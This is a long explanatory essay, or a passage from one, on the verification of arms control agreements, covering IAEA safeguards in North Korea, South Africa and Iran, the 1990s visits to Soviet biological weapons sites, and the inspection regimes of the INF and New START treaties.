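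The Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council. North Korea later suspended its withdrawal and accepted, in principle, inspections of its seven declared sites. But the IAEA reported in 1994 that North Korea had at first blocked some of the measures inspectors needed at the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Samples from a plant that North Korea had declared and opened to inspectors made it very hard to believe its claim that it had separated plutonium only once. To determine how much it had separated, the IAEA needed waste samples from sites that North Korea had not opened. The IAEA's right to inspect those sites led to a formal finding against North Korea, but the agency got no waste to analyse.

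### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa cooperated more with inspectors than North Korea had, and they had a longer nuclear history to check. It joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement that September. The IAEA's General Conference asked Blix to verify that South Africa's inventory was complete, and the agency submitted its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* to the conference the next year.

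The main concern in South Africa was highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could weigh and measure the uranium in store, but they also had to judge whether it was all that the country's pilot enrichment plant, which had already closed, had ever made.

An enrichment plant divides uranium into a small stream with more of the useful isotope, uranium-235, and a large leftover stream with less, called the tails. No uranium-235 disappears on the way, so whatever goes in must come out in one stream or the other. If a plant takes in F kilograms of uranium, and the fractions of uranium-235 in the feed, product and tails are f, p and w, the quantity of product is

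P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant took in 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235, and enriched it to 80%. If the tails, the depleted uranium left over, averaged 0.40% uranium-235, the plant made about 391 kilograms of product. If they averaged 0.38%, it made about 416. The difference of 25 kilograms contains about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, and the IAEA's threshold for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. A single overall balance is therefore too imprecise to rule out that a bomb's worth is missing.

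Detailed operating records reduce the uncertainty. If a log shows that the plant filled a certain cylinder of tails in a certain week at a certain enrichment, an inspector can find the cylinder and measure it. Each cylinder that matches its entry gives some reason to trust the neighbouring entries. A forger would have to invent years of figures that satisfied the equation above, matched the uranium still in the yard and agreed with what the people who had run the plant remembered.

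This kind of checking depends heavily on the host state, which holds the archives, controls access to the closed buildings and can tell former staff to talk. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) wrote in *Nuclear verification in South Africa* that the task took a great deal of effort and wide cooperation from the South African authorities in giving access to disused plants and operating archives. All three had worked in the IAEA's safeguards department, so they were describing their own organisation's success. The speakers in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded dialogues, likewise described the work as constructing a nuclear history and stressed the importance of transparency.

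South Africa did not disclose its nuclear weapons programme at first. On 24 March 1993, eighteen months after the safeguards agreement, President F. W. de Klerk announced that the country had built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. The IAEA learned of the programme from this announcement, not from routine inspection. It then had to check the history of the weapons programme as well as the country's stock of nuclear material.

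The announcement also made the figures easier to reconcile. By September 1993 the inspectors had traced the uranium that had passed through the weapons programme, which South Africa had not previously reported. According to Harvard's Belfer Center, the IAEA could then conclude that the amount of highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced was consistent with South Africa's initial declaration. Inspectors continued to check whether the account of low enriched uranium was complete.

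The method could support no finding stronger than "consistent with". This meant that, within the precision of the balance, nobody could identify a gap between the records, the measured stock and the plant's physical limits. A few kilograms could still have been missing within that margin. Even so, the evidence was much stronger than that on Iraq's biological weapons, for which UNSCOM never had a firm balance. Like Iraq, South Africa had disposed of its weapons without inspectors present, but its uranium and the archives of the plant that made it survived.

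### Iran's stock and the broken chain

Iran used to be under much heavier inspection than either country. Before June 2025 the IAEA carried out near-daily inspections there, as The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* noted. Inspectors knew the declared uranium well, but the agency had open disputes with Iran over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared places, and on 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance over them.

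Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors for their safety. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June 2026, gave the agency's estimate of the enriched uranium that Iran held in gas-plant form, as uranium hexafluoride, when the attacks began:

| Enrichment (uranium-235) | Kilograms of uranium |
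|---|---|
| Up to 2% | 2,391.1 |
| Up to 5% | 6,024.4 |
| Up to 20% | 184.1 |
| Up to 60% | 440.9 |

The bottom row matters most because weapons usually need about 90% enrichment, and most of the work of getting there is already done at 60%. The 440.9 kilograms contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's threshold. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. For the remaining 8, less than 2% of the total, they relied on what Iran had told them and on estimates from past operating records. At that time, the records and the measurements agreed.

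Inspectors measure a cylinder of uranium, close it with a seal that shows if anyone has opened it, and may leave a camera running beside it. If the seal is intact at the next visit and the camera has recorded nothing unusual, they can rely on the earlier measurement instead of weighing the cylinder again. Inspectors call this unbroken chain of evidence "continuity of knowledge". If the chain breaks, the earlier measurement still shows what was there when it was made, but only a new measurement can establish what is there now.

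Inspectors' continuity of knowledge can weaken before it is lost. Some years before the attacks, Iran failed to respond to requests for access to the IAEA's monitoring equipment. Crisis Group quoted the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warning his Board that confidence in maintaining continuity of knowledge was declining and could decline further. Since February 2021 inspectors have also had no access to the workshops that make Iran's centrifuges. The IAEA therefore cannot tell how many centrifuges Iran has, which matters if some of the missing uranium has gone to an undeclared site.

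The June 2026 report stated that the agency could not provide any information on the stock's current size, composition or whereabouts, or on whether Iran had stopped enriching. The next reports changed little. In the latest, dated 13 November 2026 and quoted in The Business Times, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier and "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which is not a finding that Iran has diverted anything. Five days later he told reporters that the agency could not say where the material was or what had happened to it, according to ABC Color's *El OIEA pide a Irán cooperación* (2026). Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that under IAEA guidelines inspectors should normally verify such material every month.

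Other sources, such as satellite images, can indicate where nuclear material may be but cannot measure it. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. It asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran did not agree. Grossi said in March that he believed a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was there.

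Inspectors know of one enrichment plant, also at Isfahan, only from Iran's declaration. Iran told the IAEA about it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material, as Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reported. Iran has since said that the plant was attacked, which the IAEA cannot confirm.

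Iran's stated reasons for keeping inspectors out are not frivolous. It argues that normal inspection is impossible under the threat of further attack, and the United States and Israel did strike again on 28 February 2026. It also accuses both countries of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes, and the June 2025 attacks began a day after the IAEA Board's finding against Iran. An American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear work has added to its fear that what inspectors learn will leak. North Korea made a similar argument in 1993, when it cited a military exercise and accused IAEA officials of siding with its enemies.

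The IAEA acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation, but maintains that no party can suspend a safeguards agreement. France, Germany, Britain and the United States make the same point in a joint statement that Farrey delivered to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They add that, according to the agency, no technical or safety reason now prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged plants. The United States did some of the bombing, which complicates the statement. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council that September.

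Iran still admits inspectors to the Bushehr nuclear power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%, and they went there in June and September 2026. The inspectors check real material there, but Bushehr is the site where a diversion to weapons is least likely, and their visits provide no information about the 440.9 kilograms.

If inspectors return, they can compare what they find with the old figure of 441 kilograms, but that comparison alone will not settle much. If they find 300 kilograms, the other 141 might be under rubble, in another tunnel, or in centrifuges somewhere else, and Iran could blame the bombing for the shortfall, which would be hard to check. Physical traces could narrow the possibilities. Swipes with particles enriched well above 60% would be evidence of further enrichment. A laboratory can also estimate when uranium was last purified from its decay products,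 although these build up far more slowly than americium does in plutonium. For any of this, inspectors need a new account from Iran of what survived and where it is. The safeguards agreement requires Iran to report on the damaged plants and their material without delay, and by mid-November 2026 it had not done so.

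## Visits to Soviet and Russian biological laboratories, 1991 to 1994

Biological weapons leave inspectors much less to measure than nuclear material does. Staff can remove evidence by sterilising a fermenter, and a few vials in a freezer are enough to restart production. Nuclear inspectors can date plutonium from its americium, and could still identify Iran's missing uranium if someone found it.

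The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans these weapons but provides for no inspections. It had 189 member states in December 2025, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026). Under a scheme of "confidence-building measures" begun in 1986, each state is meant to send in a yearly return on its relevant laboratories and activities, and decides whether to publish it. CBW Events, a project that reports on the Convention's meetings, wrote in August 2025 that the share of states sending returns had risen steadily for about a decade. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence-building measures*, still described participation as low, doubted that the returns were complete and accurate, and noted that few people analyse them. In 2022 the members set up a working group whose mandate includes compliance and verification, according to UNIDIR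 (2026). CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported that the group was meeting again in August 2026.

### A defector and four sites

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. His institute belonged to Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical agency, which the Soviet Union had created in 1973 as cover for work on germ weapons. Western governments had suspected such a programme since 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a plant at Sverdlovsk. But Christopher Davis, who worked in British defence intelligence, recalled in Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that these suspicions had met much scepticism.

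Pasechnik's information persuaded President Bush and Margaret Thatcher to confront Mikhail Gorbachev. On 15 May 1990 Lev Zaikov, a member of the Soviet leadership, had sent Gorbachev a memo on biological weapons, which the National Security Archive has published in translation. When Thatcher raised the matter three weeks later, Gorbachev replied that there were apparently facilities in the field "but not quite in this direction", according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2011). He invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat that year.

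Participants from both sides published accounts. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, wrote a chapter in VERTIC's *Verification Yearbook 2002*. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief and the hosts' guide, moved to the United States in 1992 and told his story in Alibek and Handelman's *Biohazard* (1999). Both men wrote years later and had a personal interest in how their roles were seen. Kelly had given much of his career to the visits, and Alibek presents himself as an insider who had already turned against the programme.

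Kelly and Alibek give different accounts of who chose the four sites. Kelly wrote that the two sides agreed on them, and that the visitors wanted these sites because Pasechnik knew them well. According to Alibek, the foreign ministry left the choice to Biopreparat, and his chief told him to decide which installations they could "sacrifice". The accounts may be compatible. Alibek put Pasechnik's institute on his list partly because the visitors were likely to demand it, and he had no reason to know how the visitors had decided which sites they wanted.

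Before anyone travelled, the two sides had to agree on the length of each visit, the boundaries of each site and the vaccinations visitors needed. Kelly thought these negotiations gave the hosts time to clean up and rehearse.

### How the hosts prepared

Alibek had started preparing in 1988, a year before Pasechnik left. A task force with the equivalent of $400,000 drew up blueprints for an imaginary biodefence plant, to explain why Soviet laboratories had so much high-containment space. Employees memorised a manual of answers to every question the planners could think of, such as what a particular room was for. When the director of the institute doing this work warned Alibek that only the most gullible visitor would believe the giant fermenters made pesticides, Alibek told him to try again.

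Fifteen visitors arrived in Moscow in January 1991, with two days for each site. Their bus driver had orders not to hurry, and the site directors had orders to stock vodka and cognac. The directors gave long lectures and lunches. By the second site, the visitors were refusing the refreshments and asking to start work.

The second site was Obolensk, south of Moscow, where Biopreparat studied plague, anthrax and other bacteria. The director said that his guests could see whatever they wanted but might have to spend a couple of weeks in quarantine if they entered certain laboratories. Alibek had ordered the whole place disinfected the weekend before, and he wrote that the visitors could have walked through in shirtsleeves but that the warning made them hesitate. According to Kelly, however, the hosts denied the team access to the plague laboratories and aerosol test chambers, and gave quarantine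 as a spurious reason.

Davis asked to see a building that, according to Alibek, held Obolensk's newest explosive test chamber. His guide at first could not find the key to one room, and the light inside did not work. Davis took out a torch and the guide tried to grab it. After an argument in the conference room, Davis went back with the torch and saw dents and pits in the walls near the door. He said that someone had been setting off explosives. The guide said the builders had made the marks while hammering a badly made door into place. He had not used the cover story in the manual, which told staff to admit the explosions and say that they were testing defences against aerosols.

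### What the visitors could infer

At Vector, the virus institute at Koltsovo in Siberia, the visitors saw fermenters larger than any a Western company would use for vaccines. Kelly wrote that the most serious incident there came when technical staff admitted to research on smallpox and senior officials contradicted them. Under a World Health Organization resolution, the Soviet Union could keep that virus only at an institute in Moscow. Alibek's account of the visit mentions no such admission. He recalled keeping the visitors on the ground floor, below the smallpox and Ebola laboratories, and putting them off when they asked to take air samples and smears. He had feared for months that they would bring equipment to detect viral DNA, which would have given them irrefutable evidence of smallpox, but they brought none.

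The accounts agree about a milling machine at Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad. Such mills can grind a dried culture into particles small enough to inhale. Alibek thought his staff had removed every trace of weapons work, but the machine had been too heavy to move and he had forgotten it. A visitor asked what it was for, and the deputy director said it milled salt.

Each of these things could have had an innocent explanation, but together a mill, an explosive chamber and oversized fermenters fitted a weapons programme much better than a vaccine business. The lies added to the evidence, since the director of a site with an innocent use for its mill would probably have known what it was for. The visitors correctly concluded that they were seeing a weapons programme, and over dinner at Obolensk Davis told Alibek through an interpreter that he did not believe any of the explanations.

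Proving a violation was harder, because the Convention permits work on dangerous organisms for protective purposes, and defensive research uses much of the same equipment. The visitors could not examine documents, and they had too little time to pursue any one question. Samples would not always have helped. According to The Spectator (1993), the Leningrad institute used harmless vaccine strains because it stood in the middle of a city, so a swab there might have found the same strains as one taken at a legitimate vaccine laboratory. At Koltsovo, however, the mere presence of smallpox broke a rule, and a few smears might have established it regardless of what officials said about their staff's admission.

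Biopreparat reported to its superiors that the delegation had become suspicious but could prove nothing.

### Soviet visitors in America

The Soviet side had insisted on return visits, and in December 1991 thirteen of its experts, including Alibek, toured four American sites. Three of the sites had been part of the weapons programme that President Nixon ended in 1969. According to Kelly, the experts saw decaying storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, partly dismantled aerosol chambers at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and working test grids at Dugway in Utah. The Soviet side claimed that the United States had mothballed its capability and could revive it. Kelly took this as an obvious attempt to match Western complaints about Soviet plants.

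Alibek expected to find an American weapons programme on the visit. At Fort Detrick he saw two anthrax specialists, where the Soviet Union had two thousand. The Soviet delegation demanded to see a building that it took for a test chamber and found a heap of grey powder, which the Americans said was salt for icy roads. A colonel tasted it and confirmed that it was. At Pine Bluff another officer stopped the bus and climbed a water tower to inspect it.

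By then Alibek was convinced that the Americans no longer had a programme, but the defence ministry officers were not. A colleague had told him that, before the trip, Biopreparat's chief had given instructions to come back with evidence of weapons whatever they saw. The delegation's ten-page report came with a summary by the chief and one of the delegates, which claimed that the visit had proved an American programme existed. It went to the Kremlin with a recommendation to continue offensive research. Visitors' reports can be distorted in the same way as hosts' declarations when the people who commission them have a stake in the findings.

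### The trilateral agreement and its collapse

In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a joint statement, known as the Trilateral Agreement, that allowed their experts to visit any non-military biological site at any time, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. In practice, visitors gave about a day's notice, or named the site on a Friday and arrived on the Monday.

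The process began with an inquiry that Yeltsin had ordered into the Leningrad institute. Russian academics conducted it, though according to Kelly the American and British observers asked the questions while the academics watched. The academics concluded that the institute was currently doing nothing wrong, but the observers thought the inquiry was superficial.

In late 1993 and January 1994 teams visited plants at Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk, and returned to Obolensk. The agreement entitled them to four sites in a round. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations of concern, but the Russians defined a site by legal ownership and would let the visitors next door only if they gave up another of their four sites. Letting the host define a site weakened the visitors' right to go anywhere. Even so, Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk all contained evidence of work since 1975,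 when the Convention came into force, including aerosol chambers, large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons.

Russian teams made their own visits in early 1994. At Vigo, Indiana, in a plant owned by Pfizer, they found the ruins of an anthrax factory that clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets, there and at its site in Groton, Connecticut, that it let the Russians in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company. In Liverpool the Russians visited Evans Medical, which they suspected of making anthrax. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops in the Gulf War. With government advisers present, it gave the Russians access without much trouble.

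No American or British team entered a Russian military laboratory. The defence ministry had its own institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk, which University of Maryland (2013) slides list separately from Biopreparat's. A general told Alibek in 1990 that no foreigner would get into them. In April 1994 a British minister, Douglas Hogg, told Parliament that experts had visited five sites in Russia under the agreement, all non-military (Hansard, 1994). Kelly described Biopreparat as the periphery of the programme, and if he was right, five visits to its plants gave little information about the core.

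Negotiations stalled over the military sites and over past weapons programmes. In April 1994 the Americans and British gave a confidential account of their old programmes. The Russians gave theirs in October, and it fell well short of what the others expected. Without a full account, the visitors had to rely on defectors and satellites. The process ended after Russia's foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state about it in April 1996 and received no reply.

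The visits confirmed what Pasechnik said about the places he knew, and Alibek later confirmed that the hosts had lied. Some plants dismantled equipment or changed their work, though Kelly was unsure how much the visits contributed to this. He noted that six years after the process ended, Western experts still disagreed about whether the Russian programme was running, dormant or beyond revival.

### Twenty-one measures

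During the trilateral visits, a group of government experts known as VEREX studied whether compliance with the Convention could be verified. Its mandate, which the United Nations published with the group's final report, was to look for measures that could determine whether a state held germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. That wording comes from the Convention, and it explains the trouble at Obolensk. Finding plague in a laboratory does not by itself show a violation, because the inspector also has to know how much there is and what it is for.

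The group examined 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Some can be carried out from a distance, such as satellite surveillance, declarations, and data on what a country buys and sells. The rest need people or instruments on site, such as interviews, audits, sampling, medical examinations and continuous monitoring. The experts judged that no measure would be sufficient alone. They concluded that some, singly or in combination, would strengthen the Convention, and that the measures would help "to varying degrees" to raise confidence that states were complying.

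Combining inspection with document review and interviews makes a false story harder to sustain, as UNSCOM showed with Iraq's growth medium. A swab from the Leningrad mill might have shown only a vaccine strain, which the deputy director could have explained. He would have found it harder to make that explanation agree with the mill's purchase order, the electricity bills and separate interviews with the technicians who cleaned the mill. But audits and interviews need far more access than the visitors to Biopreparat ever had.

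### The American case against a protocol

From 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol to add verification measures. The chairman's draft of 2001 provided for declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. The American delegate, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft on 25 July, and International Information Programs published his statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

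Mahley's main argument concerned numbers. Chemical weapons need ingredients that a limited number of recognisable factories make, so inspectors can list those factories and visit them all. Almost any biological laboratory of some size could be turned to weapons, and the United States alone had thousands of them, perhaps tens of thousands. Governments would therefore declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random selection of that. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has 10,000 capable laboratories, declares 500 and receives 50 visits a year. If one laboratory is illicit and it is as likely to be on the list as any other, the chance that inspectors visit it in a given year is

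500/10,000 × 50/500 = 0.5%

A government that knew which laboratory was illicit would leave it off the list, and the chance would fall to zero.

He also argued that visits would endanger commercial and biodefence secrets at innocent sites, and that a company using its right to conceal things would look guilty. He said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not yield useful, accurate or complete information.

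Supporters of the protocol replied that declarations, visits and investigations were meant to work together, so that a government considering a weapons programme could never be confident of hiding it. Nobody, they said, expected routine visits to find a secret laboratory. Investigators would follow the evidence, as the visitors to Biopreparat had gone to places that Pasechnik had described. Pearson, Dando and Sims, in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, called the US rejection an error and pointed out that more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks had backed the chairman's text as the basis for a decision. The Acronym Institute reported that some delegates suspected others of rushing to endorse the text because they expected the Americans to reject it. Leonard, another American witness before Congress that month, conceded that the draft was imperfect but thought it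 would still improve American security, according to International Information Programs (2001).

The Biopreparat visits support Mahley on completeness, because four years of visits never reached the military laboratories. But they count against his claim that on-site work yields nothing useful, because a few days at each site convinced experienced visitors that the cover stories were false. His worry about commercial secrets was not new. Kelly believed that the reaction of Pfizer and the wider American drug industry to the Russian visits had contributed to the rejection.

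The talks collapsed that summer. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that secret American biodefence research was testing the limits of the Convention. Diplomats told Jenni Rissanen, who wrote about the episode in the same VERTIC yearbook, that the United States had left this work out of its annual returns.

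## Inspectors at the missile factory gate, and what was lost when inspections stopped

A ballistic missile is much harder to hide than a vial of anthrax, because few factories can assemble one and it has to leave the factory by road or rail in a very large container. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987. The treaty let inspectors check what came out of a missile plant without going inside.

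The treaty banned ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and gave both sides three years to destroy the ones they had. Western Europe worried most about the SS-20, a mobile Soviet missile that carried three warheads.

### Checking the lists

Each side first declared its missiles, launchers and support equipment and their locations, then updated the declaration every six months. It also had to report moving a missile between sites within 48 hours of the missile's arrival. The text is in the State Department's *Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

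In July and August 1988 the two sides carried out more than 150 "baseline" inspections to compare the lists with what was at the bases. A visiting team named the base it would inspect only after its scheduled landing time, and its hosts then had nine hours to take it there. Inspectors could patrol the perimeter, guard the exits and look inside any building or container large enough to hold a banned item, but not inside smaller ones.

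Other inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed, 2,692 of them by May 1991. Each side could also make short-notice visits to current and former missile sites, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. The total allowed over thirteen years was 185.

Each side had a right to make all these visits, but only to places on the lists. It relied on its own satellites to check everywhere else, and the treaty made some of that work easier. For three years at most, either side could name a base for long-range mobile missiles up to six times a year. The other side then had six hours to open the shelter roofs and move the missiles into the open, where they had to stay until twelve hours after the request.

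### Two missiles that looked alike

Destroying the declared SS-20s did not stop the Soviet Union from building more. The plant that had assembled them, at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres from Moscow, was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty permitted. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of the official American history, explains that an SS-20 could have left the plant in an SS-25 canister, because the two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars. But the SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long respectively, so inspectors had to detect a 20-centimetre difference inside a closed canister.

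The treaty let each side keep up to 30 inspectors living beside one of the other's plants for up to thirteen years. The Americans went to Votkinsk. The United States made no permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so for reciprocity the Soviet inspectors went to a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The plant belonged to a private company, Hercules, and 400 to 500 vehicles passed through its gates in an average week. The inspectors checked large loads with a tape measure and a fixed rod. They were entitled to install imaging equipment but chose not to.

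### What happened at the gate

The American compound at Votkinsk stood about 50 yards from the plant's main exit. Inspectors worked in pairs, patrolled the 4.7-kilometre perimeter and watched the gate around the clock. One of their commanders, Colonel George Connell, told the Boston Globe that he was "paid to be skeptical". The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, set out the procedure:

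1. Anything large and heavy enough to be an SS-20, or its longest stage, had to leave through a single gate. The plant could have at most two other exits, with sensors on them.
2. Before such a shipment reached the gate, Soviet staff declared whether it contained a missile or stage at least that large and heavy.
3. The Americans could weigh and measure any vehicle. If it was too small or too light, they let it go.
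4. If a large vehicle supposedly contained no missile, they could look inside. The Soviet side had to show that any big crate or covered object was not an SS-20 or its longest stage.
5. If the vehicle did contain a missile, they could measure the canister from outside and X-ray its contents.
6. Eight times a year they could have a canister opened and measure the missile's stages. The missile stayed in its canister, and a Soviet escort was present.

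The Americans decided not to install scales, so they relied on size and imaging. They never saw the assembly halls. The procedure did not cover warheads, because the missiles received theirs after leaving Votkinsk, as Lifflander (2015) noted in The Moscow Times. Each month the American team leader gave the escorts a factual report of what had left and what the inspectors had measured. The hosts could add comments, both sides signed it, and each kept a copy. Once the missiles were gone, neither government could dispute the measurements without contradicting a report it had signed.

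Opening eight canisters a year would have been a weak check by itself. In an invented example where 100 canisters left in a year and five held SS-20s, eight random openings would have had about a 35% chance of finding at least one. If only one canister held a banned missile, the chance would have been 8%. The inspectors also had to save some openings for the end of the year, or the plant would have known that the remaining canisters would not be opened. X-raying every missile would close these gaps, which is why the American government did not consider its monitoring fully operational until the X-ray machine worked.

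### The X-ray dispute of March 1990

The machine, called CargoScan, measured the second stage as a cable pulled the railcar through a building. The treaty entitled the Americans to use it, but Soviet engineers had to finish the building, and Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, the equipment and the operating procedures. For more than a year and a half after the first inspectors arrived, missiles left Votkinsk without being X-rayed.

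The Americans tested CargoScan in January 1990 and declared it ready. In late February Soviet officials raised concerns about the storage of its magnetic tapes, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. Some of these concerns may have been about secrecy, since an X-ray of a permitted missile records details of its design and the tapes would still hold those details after the inspection.

On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant. The inspectors measured it by hand and asked to scan it, but the Soviet side refused. Both sides agreed to keep the car in a building inside the American compound, under constant American watch. This preserved what nuclear inspectors call continuity of knowledge until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced that the car was leaving at once and that others would follow without scans. The American commander protested that the plant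 was denying a treaty right. He had photographs taken, and the canister was opened at his request. According to the Federation of American Scientists, two more missiles left that day after only manual checks.

The American secretary of state, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart. Experts from both governments spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what CargoScan could measure. The system was in use by the end of March.

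The Soviet side's willingness to open the first canister and to settle within weeks suggests that it was not smuggling out SS-20s. But the Americans had no evidence of what was inside the other two canisters, and they could not get it once those cars had left. The dispute also showed the value of having more than one right of inspection, because the inspectors could still open a canister when the host blocked the X-ray.

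### The 9M729, a missile that inspectors never saw

The inspection rights lasted thirteen years and ended in 2001, but the ban on missiles had no end date. American inspectors remained at the Votkinsk gate under another treaty, START, until it expired in December 2009.

In 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had violated the INF Treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile. It repeated the finding every year through 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. American officials later identified the missile as the 9M729. Even a full team at Votkinsk would have missed it, because the inspectors were looking for ballistic missile stages at one plant, and the 9M729 came from a different design bureau, Novator in Yekaterinburg.

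The American case rested on intelligence about flight tests. Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test could be lawful by itself. The treaty let a country test a cruise missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was not meant for ground use and the launcher was used only for tests. But a missile that had passed both tests could fly a banned distance from a mobile launcher. The United States did not publish its tracking data, so outsiders could not check this reasoning.

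Russia denied any violation and, as the Carnegie Moscow Center reported, defended its tests under the fixed-launcher exemption. In January 2019 Russian officers said that the 9M729 could fly no more than 480 kilometres, and displayed its canister and launcher to journalists and foreign military attachés near Moscow. The Americans stayed away, arguing correctly that displaying a missile does not establish its range. Russia also chose which canister to show and when to show it. An inspector entitled to pick a missile and examine its fuel tank and engine might have narrowed the disagreement considerably, but the treaty never gave inspectors that right. Even before 2001, inspectors at missile bases could only look at a missile from the outside and measure it.

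NATO members supported the American finding. On 2 February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August.

### New START with inspectors and without them

New START, which Russia and the United States signed in 2010, had inspections for nine years and then none for almost six. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. Both countries had until 5 February 2018 to meet the limits, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

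Each side could make 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, the hosts had to tell the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried before the inspectors chose one to check. The hosts then removed that missile's nose cone so that the inspectors could count the warheads. The hosts could cover each warhead to hide its design.

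Suppose, again with invented figures, that a country had 300 deployed missiles and had put extra warheads on 30 of them. Ten random checks a year would have had about a 66% chance of exposing at least one of the 30 in the first year, and about a 96% chance over three years. If only two missiles carried extra warheads, the chance in one year would have been about 7%. The inspections were therefore good at catching militarily significant cheating but not a small excess.

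Inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, and the visits never resumed. The United States and Russia went on exchanging data twice a year and notifying each other when weapons moved or changed status, and had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. In August 2022 Russia refused to let inspectors return, saying that Western sanctions and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from working in the United States.

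Russia's last declared total, in September 2022, was 1,549 warheads, one below the New START limit. In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in violation for refusing inspections, the first such finding under the treaty. It also said it could not determine whether Russia had kept to the warhead limit throughout 2022, the Arms Control Association reported. But it thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year, and that any earlier excess had not been militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Inspections were unlikely to catch an excess of a few warheads, but they would have given much better grounds for ruling out a large one.

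Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation that February. He demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine, and that Britain and France join any future talks. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Thomas Wright, formerly of the National Security Council, later called what remained a "zombie extension", RFE/RL reported.

After that, American reports relied on what the United States could observe on its own. As of July 2023, the State Department saw no significant Russian activity above the limits, but it warned that its confidence would "diminish over time" without verification, according to the Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. It judged that in 2024 Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might at times have exceeded it by a small number.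 The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement rested on national technical means. Satellites can count silos, submarines and bombers, so estimates of launchers probably suffered less than estimates of warheads, which are hidden under nose cones. The United States could still estimate warheads from intelligence, but it no longer had a declared figure for each missile or a way to check one.

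### After 5 February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, without verification. Donald Trump called it a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in February that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Without inspections or data exchanges, each side has to judge from its own intelligence whether the other is keeping to them.

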